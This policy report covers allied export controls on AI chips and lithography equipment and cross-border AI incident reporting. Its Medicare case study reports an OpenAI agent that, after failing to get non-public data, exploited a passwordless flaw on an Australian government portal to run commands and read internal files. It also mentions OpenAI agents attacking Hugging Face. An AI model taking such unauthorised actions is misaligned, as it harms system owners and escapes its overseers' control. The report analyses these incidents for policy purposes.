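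A European law would also not bind the US government. If the US again required a licence for foreign access, as it did in June, a developer facing an EU demand would have to break American law, pay the European fine or leave the European market. Most would probably obey the US government. A law of its own would have given Britain more leverage with Anthropic, but the White House withdrew its request because of lobbying in Washington.

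AISI wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that several other national institutes use it, including the American one, and argue that AISI should build on this kind of work and depend less on early access to models. This role would be more secure than pre-release testing because neither a developer nor Washington can easily take it away. It would also be smaller, since somebody still has to run the software on the newest models before the public gets them.

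## Will partners enforce controls on chips and chipmaking equipment?

Several partner governments have written export controls on chips or chipmaking equipment into law, but hardly any have done the same for the testing of frontier models. The Netherlands has even withdrawn licences it had granted to ASML. But according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November 2026 that his government was trying to stop the MATCH Act, an American bill on chipmaking equipment. The bill would give allies a deadline to match American controls, after which Washington would apply its own law to their products. The Dutch already restrict some of these machines, but they object to another government deciding which ones.

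### The supply chain, stage by stage

American firms such as Nvidia usually design advanced AI chips, using mostly American software. Making the chips requires lithography machines. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the ones that use extreme ultraviolet light, which print the finest patterns. ASML and Japan's Nikon also make immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses such machines to make fairly advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Another Japanese firm, Tokyo Electron, makes equipment that deposits and etches thin layers of material. Washington wants the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop sales of the more advanced equipment to China and repairs to machines already there.

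Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It has to identify the real customer behind each order, since a banned company can order through another firm. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon that TSMC had made, apparently for a different Chinese customer. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese firms now need government permission to supply them.

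AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. The US government wants them to withhold it from Chinese AI chipmakers.

Finished chips travel inside servers through ports such as Singapore's and Malaysia's, where customs officers can check whether the cargo goes where the papers say. But a company in China may not need to import the chips if it can rent their computing power from a data centre elsewhere. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies apparently could rent time in those countries on the best chips, which they could not lawfully buy. The partner's role here is to make data centres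 identify their customers and those customers' owners.

### Licences, checks and goods made abroad

All of these roles depend on export licences. Officials may review each application on its merits, or start from a "presumption of denial", under which they refuse unless the exporter gives a strong reason to approve. Two governments can therefore have the same list of restricted goods but very different controls.

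A licence usually names the buyer and the purpose. In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer before or after delivery to see whether the goods are there and how the buyer is using them. These checks work better for a lithography machine, which is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers, than for a chip that fits in a hand. American officials also need Beijing's agreement to make such visits in China.

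Ordinary export law covers goods that leave a country's own territory, but American law also covers some goods made abroad. It covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also cover a product with no American parts. That rule applies to specified goods made directly with American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was made with such technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory has American machines, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need an American licence before it goes to China.

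Washington used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced AI chips in October 2022. In December 2024 it extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory. The December change exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls by then, but not equipment shipped from South Korea. Washington can fine a foreign firm that breaks the rule or cut it off from American suppliers. ASML would find the threat of a cutoff hard to ignore because it gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego.

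### How CoCom shared the work

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, did similar work during the Cold War. It began operating in Paris in 1950 without a treaty, and by its end in 1994 it had seventeen members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed by consensus on lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could object. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and enforced them itself.

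Members of CoCom, the Western committee on export controls, argued for decades over its purpose, according to Michael Mastanduno's history *Economic Containment* (1992). Washington at first wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy. The Europeans would accept only a narrower embargo on goods with clear military value, and by 1954 they had largely got their way. Mastanduno argues that the committee worked best when the United States justified restricting each item on military grounds and followed the rules itself. In the 1970s the United States became the most frequent applicant for exceptions, and its partners grew less willing to give up sales.

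National enforcement also failed badly at least once. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large machines for milling ship propellers, and the Norwegian state arms firm Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. American officials believed this equipment helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarines. Toshiba Machine had obtained its export licence by telling Japanese officials that it was selling a simpler machine. After the sale became public in 1987, a Japanese court fined the company only two million yen. Japan then lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more inspectors, and the US Congress barred imports from the two companies for three years.

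Washington had less success when it tried to bypass its partners. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American controls to European firms making equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline under American licences. The British, French, Italian and West German governments backed the contracts, and Reagan lifted the measure that November. All four governments belonged to CoCom and kept enforcing its lists.

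CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no veto over individual sales, but changing its control lists requires consensus, and Russia is a member. A small group of governments therefore imposed the recent controls on chipmaking equipment in parallel, without a common list.

### What partners have done since 2023

| Partner | Instrument and date | Scope | Acceptance reached |
|---|---|---|---|
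| Netherlands | Ministerial regulation, in force 1 September 2023; extended in September 2024 and April 2025 | Advanced immersion lithography and some deposition equipment; later, older immersion models and some measuring equipment | In law, and kept to at a cost |
| Japan | Ministerial order under the foreign exchange and trade act, in force 23 July 2023 | 23 types of equipment, with individual licences outside 42 favoured destinations | In law |
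| South Korea | Mainly American rules of October 2022 and December 2024 | Memory for China; equipment for Korean-owned factories in China | Taking part, mostly under American law |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010, applied to AI chips from 14 July 2025 | Export, transshipment and transit of American AI chips | In law, with little public record of enforcement |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | American export licences, announced November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for the firms G42 and Humain | Taking part and paying, under American conditions |

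The Netherlands has the clearest record. It has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 by not renewing a licence. Its 2023 export regulation applies to every destination outside the European Union and does not name China. Late that year, the government partly revoked ASML's licence for two immersion models, and some Chinese customers did not get machines they had ordered. In September 2024, it took over licensing for two older models that the US government had been controlling directly. ASML then applied to the Dutch government for those licences, so the Dutch government gained authority by adopting an existing control.

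The measures had limits. China's share of ASML's sales of lithography systems rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, because Chinese firms bought older models and hurried to take delivery of newer ones. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan also still let their firms service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which American toolmakers are not allowed to do. This servicing keeps existing machines running, which weakens the effect of banning new ones.

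Japan's order doesn't name China either. Tokyo presented it as a way to prevent military use of Japanese goods. The government has published little about which export license applications it refuses, so outsiders can confirm that the requirement exists but not how strictly officials apply it.

South Korea has more to lose than either, because Samsung and SK Hynix own large factories in China. In October 2023 the United States gave both firms open-ended permission to bring in American equipment. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw that permission, and it then replaced it with one-year approvals. The firms now need a new approval every year, with billions of dollars of their property affected by the decision, and the Korean government can do little except lobby.

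South Korea has shown that it will adopt its own controls when it gets something in return. In 2022 it restricted exports to Russia, and the United States exempted it from the foreign direct product rule for Russia. It is more careful about China. After it signed the San Francisco Declaration, a person familiar with the matter stressed that the text did not single out China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*.

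Malaysia requires anyone who plans to export American AI chips from the country, or move them through it, to get a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The trade ministry introduced this rule under an existing law, and it took effect at once. It does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips while they stay in Malaysia. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and their imports of graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help officials notice a data centre with more chips than its known customers need.

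Singapore has done some enforcement, although its government says it has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral controls. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers that may have contained Nvidia chips would end up. A fraud charge lets Singapore punish a false statement to a supplier without judging whether the sale to the final buyer should have been illegal.

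The Gulf states accepted conditions because they wanted the chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. When the US Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42 and to Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025, it required strict security and regular reporting. Neither the full terms nor any inspection results are public. Both governments have spent heavily, but on data centres they wanted anyway, so their spending is weaker evidence of willingness than the Dutch government's decision to give up sales.

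### The American rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through "data centers in third countries".

A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. TechCrunch, cited by The Vanguard USA, put the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, 750 chips would take more than four years to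 perform enough training computation to meet California's threshold for a frontier model. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power for ordinary business without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

A company could try to avoid the BIS rule by splitting the work between several sites, but the rule adds together data centres that share resources or workloads, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It also covers access through an intermediary and chips already installed in a data centre that are later put to a restricted use. If the operator won't give enough information about its customers, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that, in that case, BIS will presume the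 supplier knew of a prohibited use. Private companies must therefore do much of the checking, whatever the local government has agreed to.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department could restrict that country's exports to the United States or blacklist companies there.

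The timing was awkward for Singapore, which had signed the San Francisco Declaration only the day before the filing. Malaysia had introduced its permit rule sixteen months earlier and was still put on the list. Washington can fairly reply that a permit rule for chips leaving Malaysia doesn't restrict renting them out within the country. But a government considering such a rule may conclude that adopting one won't gain it easier access to chips.

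### Changes of policy in Washington

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration offered partners a more explicit bargain in its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences worldwide for advanced chips and added controls on the weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Eighteen close allies and partners could buy freely. Most other countries faced limits, though an approved data-centre operator could import more by meeting security standards. Countries under an American arms embargo got almost nothing. One stated purpose was to give access to entities and destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*).

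Governments in the middle group, which included European Union members such as Poland and Portugal, resented the limits. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule until the one on rented chips came out in November 2026. For eighteen months, partners had no published terms for earning better access by tightening their own security. The Gulf deals filled some of the gap, but other governments could not read the deals' full terms and ask for the same.

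Existing obligations also became harder to follow. In May 2026, BIS (2026) had to clarify that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they were located. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023. Washington also extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates in September 2025, then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that the bureau now considers renting chips to Chinese companies to have been illegal since 2023, although its 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. A partner that allowed data centres to rent out chips on the earlier understanding may feel that the United States changed the terms afterwards.

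Washington also relaxed its own controls on China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved such exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The January 2026 conditions capped Nvidia's shipments of the chip to China at half of what it shipped for use in the United States and required Chinese buyers to screen remote users. The chips also had to pass independent testing in the United States, and they incurred a 25 per cent tariff on arrival there, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

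The United States reportedly approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports too, to get its companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia still sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of the H200 and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia did not say why.

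There is a case for selling China older chips while refusing it the machines to make its own, but the costs fall unevenly. Jeffrey Kessler, the American under secretary responsible for export controls, argued in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Chinese companies that buy American chips may also have less reason to invest in domestic ones, whereas a lithography machine helps China replace imports for years. But an American company earns the revenue from the chips and the US Treasury collects the tariff, while the Netherlands and Japan give up equipment sales. Similarly, in the 1970s the United States, CoCom's leading member, kept applying for exceptions to the group's embargo.

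It is harder to show that the H200 decision changed any partner's policy. The Netherlands and Japan kept their 2023 controls after it. In November 2026 the Dutch objected to American authority over a Dutch company, but European governments had raised the same objection in 1982. The decision is more likely to affect how partners respond to the next request, because a Dutch minister defending lost sales in parliament will be asked why Nvidia was allowed to sell.

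### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers in April 2026. American chipmaking equipment companies had complained for years that foreign rivals could make the sales they themselves had to refuse.

Under the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), American agencies would have 90 days from enactment to identify the equipment that only the United States and its allies can supply in volume, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Diplomats would meanwhile ask each supplying ally to control exports of that equipment to all of China, with a presumption of denial, and to require licences for servicing machines at the listed factories. After 120 days the agencies would report to Congress on progress and on what further incentives allies might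 need.

At the 240-day deadline, the agencies would have to either certify that every supplying ally has adopted the controls or equivalent ones, or name the allies that have not. The commerce secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". Otherwise the United States would impose its own controls on equipment from the countries named, either by restricting American components or by claiming authority over foreign equipment with any controlled American content, instead of the usual threshold of 25 per cent.

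An ally that adopted matching controls could have the American controls on its exports removed. It would then license those exports itself, as the Dutch have done for ASML's older machines since 2024. But the United States would reimpose its controls within 60 days of deciding that the ally had become materially more lenient, even if only in how it handled license applications. The law would expire after five years.

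The timetable differs between versions. The House bill as first introduced allowed 150 days, and many press accounts still use that figure. The Senate version allows 150 days, extendable by up to 90, according to Zhang. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version drafted for the annual defence bill, keeps the 240 days and adds consultation with allies when the agencies draw up the list. It would also let the agencies certify an ally's compliance confidentially, which might help a government that is willing to restrict sales but fears Chinese retaliation if it announces the restrictions.

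ASML and Tokyo Electron in particular stand to lose. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Zhang reports that ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. The servicing rules matter for Tokyo Electron as well as the ban on new equipment. South Korean firms would have some protection, because the June version exempts existing factories in China owned by companies from outside the restricted countries.

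*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government told Politico the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. Its lobbying seems to have gained little. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the defence bill. Toolmakers did win one concession, which is that they will need American permission to service restricted machines but will not face an outright ban.

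The MATCH Act had not become law by early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. If it becomes law around the end of 2026, allies would have until roughly May or August 2027, depending on the deadline in the final text.

ASML and Tokyo Electron would probably obey even if their governments refused, because they rely on American components, so the 1982 precedent offers the Dutch little reassurance. A government that passed matching rules under this deadline would formally have accepted the role, since the duty would be in its own law. But it would have much less reason to look for violations than one that had chosen the rules itself, and Toshiba Machine's false paperwork shows how much enforcement depends on officials who want to find violations.

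The defence bill also includes measures that would bind American companies. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable. Partners could more easily defend their own sacrifices if American firms had to make comparable ones. Tracking would also help countries such as Malaysia, whose customs officers can't open every server.

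### Safety, advantage or both

The safety argument is that delaying a developer's access to chips gives everyone else more time to prepare. Computing power is also easier to control than software, since only a few companies make chipmaking equipment. If a government fears that China's armed forces will use advanced AI, withholding chips from China directly reduces that danger.

The bill's sponsors speak more often about winning. Representative Maggie Goodlander said that "America, not China, should lead the world in AI" (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). Her colleague John Moolenaar wanted the next decade's growth in chip manufacturing, and its jobs, to go to the United States and allied countries (The Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*). The House text forbids any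 extension of the deadline that would harm the "technology leadership" of American companies relative to allied ones, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model or report an incident.

The Netherlands also had commercial motives for its controls. When the Dutch government explained them to parliament in March 2023, it said it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence on others, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. A partner may find controls easier to accept if they serve its own industry as well as military security.

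One serious argument against tighter controls is that they would defeat themselves by speeding up China's development of competing technology, as ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but China's own limits on H200 imports suggest that it wants to replace foreign suppliers. Chinese officials have also warned that further American restrictions would disrupt global supply chains. The controls already leak. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. This may show that the controls have failed, or only that partners and Washington have enforced them poorly.

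The controls are best understood as a security policy with a possible benefit for AI safety. They may delay a Chinese developer, but they do nothing about accidents with American models, such as the OpenAI system that got into files on an Australian government website. If Chinese developers come to rely entirely on domestic equipment, Washington and its partners will also lose the ability to offer chips in return for safety commitments. The AI Diffusion Rule was unpopular, but it tied access to security standards that a partner could meet. Under the MATCH Act, a partner would avoid American controls mainly by refusing to sell to China.

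## Will partners report AI incidents and act on each other's warnings?

None of the joint AI texts of 2026 obliges a government to warn another about an AI incident within a fixed time, although the Call for Control and the Paris call both favour sharing warnings. The main obstacle is probably that reporting an incident reveals things governments and companies would rather keep to themselves. Expense is probably a smaller obstacle, because a warning costs much less than a testing institute or a cancelled sale of lithography machines.

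### Five steps

Incident response has five steps. One is detection, which means noticing that an AI system has done something it should not have. The developer has a record of what its agent did, and the owner of the attacked computer has a record of what reached it, so either may notice first. A government that searches its own records properly may find that its networks are badly guarded.

Notification means telling the people affected and their government. An early report can alert attackers to an unfixed weakness, and it can later serve as evidence against the developer in court. Attribution means establishing which system acted, who was running it and whether anyone intended the result. Investigators usually have to compare the developer's records, which may contain trade secrets, with an intelligence agency's evidence, which may reveal how the agency collects it.

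Containment means stopping the agent and fixing the vulnerability it used. A partner can take its own server offline, but it can't switch off a model running in California, and it may need to let foreign specialists into its networks. The last step, review, means working out what went wrong and sharing the lessons, which exposes officials' mistakes as well as the developer's.

### The Medicare breach

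Australia went through all five steps in 2026, and its government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about them in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the steps in order. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

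OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. The company waited about another 29 days, until 10 September, to tell the Australian government, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that.

Services Australia, the government agency that runs the Medicare web portal, had not noticed that an OpenAI agent had breached it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its models' activity after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By October the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review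 and had told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Only OpenAI had the records of its models' activity, so no partner government could have searched them.

A duty to report within three days of learning of an incident would have brought the warning forward from September to mid-August, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that. To shorten that period, Australia would have needed either better monitoring of its own portal or a duty on developers to search their agents' records regularly.

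Australian law imposes some reporting duties, but they fit this case badly. Owners of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents, within 12 hours in the worst cases, but this duty does not extend to the developer of the attacking system. Organisations must also report serious breaches of personal information, but OpenAI had found no sign of one. Kwon told the hearing that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned it was better to give a warning with partial information.

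OpenAI eventually emailed an address where Services Australia collects tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and staff found it almost 36 hours later during their daily check of the inbox. They began verifying the claim on the Monday, and analysts at a 24-hour security centre joined them that night. On Tuesday 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness and rated the incident's impact "low". It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, at 5.26 pm, and the portal went offline at 6 pm. A named contact on each side might have saved most of those five days. But the portal had by then been open to the same attack for 88 days, so an earlier warning from OpenAI would have helped more.

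Attribution was easy because OpenAI had identified its own agent. Services Australia still checked its server logs to see whether the agent had done only what the company reported. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September, but the call it arranged with the security team in San Francisco was set for five days later. An advance agreement could have given the directorate access to the relevant records within a day.

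Australia's AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the Network, heard about the breach on 19 September, the same day as the prime minister's office. An aide to the minister had suggested bringing the institute in early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". If Britain's AISI had relied on its Australian counterpart for a warning, it would have heard no earlier than 19 September.

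The review was more public than officials had planned. The agency's security chief had wanted OpenAI to keep the breach quiet until both sides agreed to announce it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September, set up a taskforce and announced a forensic investigation. The emails came out in November because a senator had asked for them. A government that expects such exposure may hesitate to tell its partners about the next incident, but without the exposure Australians would not have learned that the warning had sat in an inbox.

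OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting. That commits them to little until someone decides which incidents count. The Australian government was already preparing AI laws for 2027 before the breach, and policy experts cited in Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) say the breach may lead it to toughen them. They also expect this to add to tensions with Washington over Australia's ban on social media for teenagers.

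### Who has to report now

The European Union has the most developed duty to report AI incidents. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A developer that has signed the Act's code of practice has two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death.

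| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Would it cover a case like Medicare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Doubtful, because the harm was small and the agent internal |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the catastrophic risk was low |
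| Britain's plan of October 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on the threshold |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer, to the OECD | Periodic | No, because companies describe their practices, not each incident |
| OECD common format | Anyone who adopts it | None | It could record the case but obliges nobody to |

Even if the European duty had applied, OpenAI would have reported to the AI Office in Brussels, and the AI Act does not require that office to pass such a report to Canberra. In Britain, AI minister Narayan has announced only that the government would consider legislation to mandate the reporting of serious incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The OECD's incident-reporting format, published in 2025, has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. It would help governments compare whatever incidents are reported.

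Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies doesn't require them to report to regulators, and the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which is working on ways to report incidents, has no regulatory powers. Washington can't promise an ally a prompt warning about an American AI agent because companies may not have promptly warned the government.

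The threshold for reporting will be hard to set. If a rule covered only serious harm, OpenAI would not have had to report the Medicare breach, which Australia rated as low in impact. But that breach exposed a weakness that someone else could have used to do more damage. A rule that covered every unauthorised access would produce far more reports, and an agency that reads its inbox once a day would struggle to find the urgent ones.

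A legal deadline doesn't guarantee prompt reporting either. Services Australia has 30 days by law to assess a suspected breach of personal data. It reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after becoming aware of them, according to federal auditors cited in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 29 days look fairly ordinary by comparison.

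### How close partners share cyber warnings

Governments that share intelligence have warned each other about hacking for decades. Most of these warnings are secret, so the public evidence on how promptly governments send them is limited and probably biased towards failures.

The Five Eyes governments often publish joint advisories. In May 2023 they described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American infrastructure. Microsoft, which published its own findings the same day, said the group had been active since mid-2021. The members may all have noticed the group late, so the gap of nearly two years doesn't prove that any of them withheld a warning.

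A prompt warning may also achieve little if the country that receives it is wary of outside help. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had discovered Chinese military hackers inside Japan's classified defence networks in the autumn of 2020. The agency's director and a senior White House official went to Tokyo to tell the government in person. A year later the Americans found that Japan had made little progress in shutting the hackers out. Japanese officials had been wary of letting another country's military into their networks, and the two sides eventually agreed that a Japanese company would look for weaknesses and an American team would review the results.

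Intelligence agencies also have a motive to keep quiet about software flaws that an enemy could exploit, because they can exploit those flaws themselves. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and had told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool it used. Hackers then built that tool into the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners. If an AI agent finds an unknown flaw during a test, the government that learns of it will have the same motive to keep quiet.

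The European Union has tried to solve the problem by law. In 2020 the European Commission concluded that member states were not systematically sharing information under the EU's first cybersecurity directive, from 2016. The directive that replaced it requires important organisations in critical sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72. When an incident affects several member states, the national authority that receives the report must inform the others without undue delay. A defined role in AI incidents would look much like this. But EU members have a common legislature and court, which the Five Eyes and the Network lack.

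### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has also been negotiating with China over warnings. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Bessent* (ABC News, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

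The United States and China reached an agreement within the week, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry used nearly the same words, but with "AI" instead of "SI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But President Trump told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

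Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks the likely trigger is an agent that gets into websites or other online resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's. Triolo also told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents.

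The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. Sources told Reuters, in a report cited by VOA, that senior officials were contacting each other directly instead. Bessent had said the two sides would use the November talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it did not mention the incident channel. In an interview the next day, Bessent said that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).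 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement.

The two governments had scheduled another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round brought the channel any closer to working. Even if the channel works, one side may not answer when relations are bad. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

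Both governments describe the channel as bilateral, and their published descriptions do not provide for passing warnings to anyone else. Washington may still inform its allies privately, but an ally whose hospitals were at risk from a Chinese or American AI agent would have no agreed right to know what the two governments had told each other.

### What a third country can add

If a channel between the United States and China worked well, partners would have less to offer. The two powers have authority over nearly all frontier developers, so they could order a company to stop a model or hand over its records, which a partner usually can't. Two governments can also keep a secret more easily than twenty, and in an emergency they wouldn't have to wait for other governments to approve a message. A partner might decide that joining a reporting scheme the two powers hardly needed wasn't worth admitting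 its own weaknesses.

But the victims of an incident may be in neither country. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Sweden had not caused the accident and could not have stopped it, but its evidence forced the disclosure. Within five months of the accident, governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any other country that a nuclear accident may affect.

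An AI agent is harder to detect than radiation because its intrusion can look like ordinary hacking or traffic. Australia had the evidence in its own server logs for 83 days without noticing it. Hugging Face did better in July, disclosing an intrusion four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the attack. That supports the case for collecting victims' evidence, though Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could have got its records without a partner's help.

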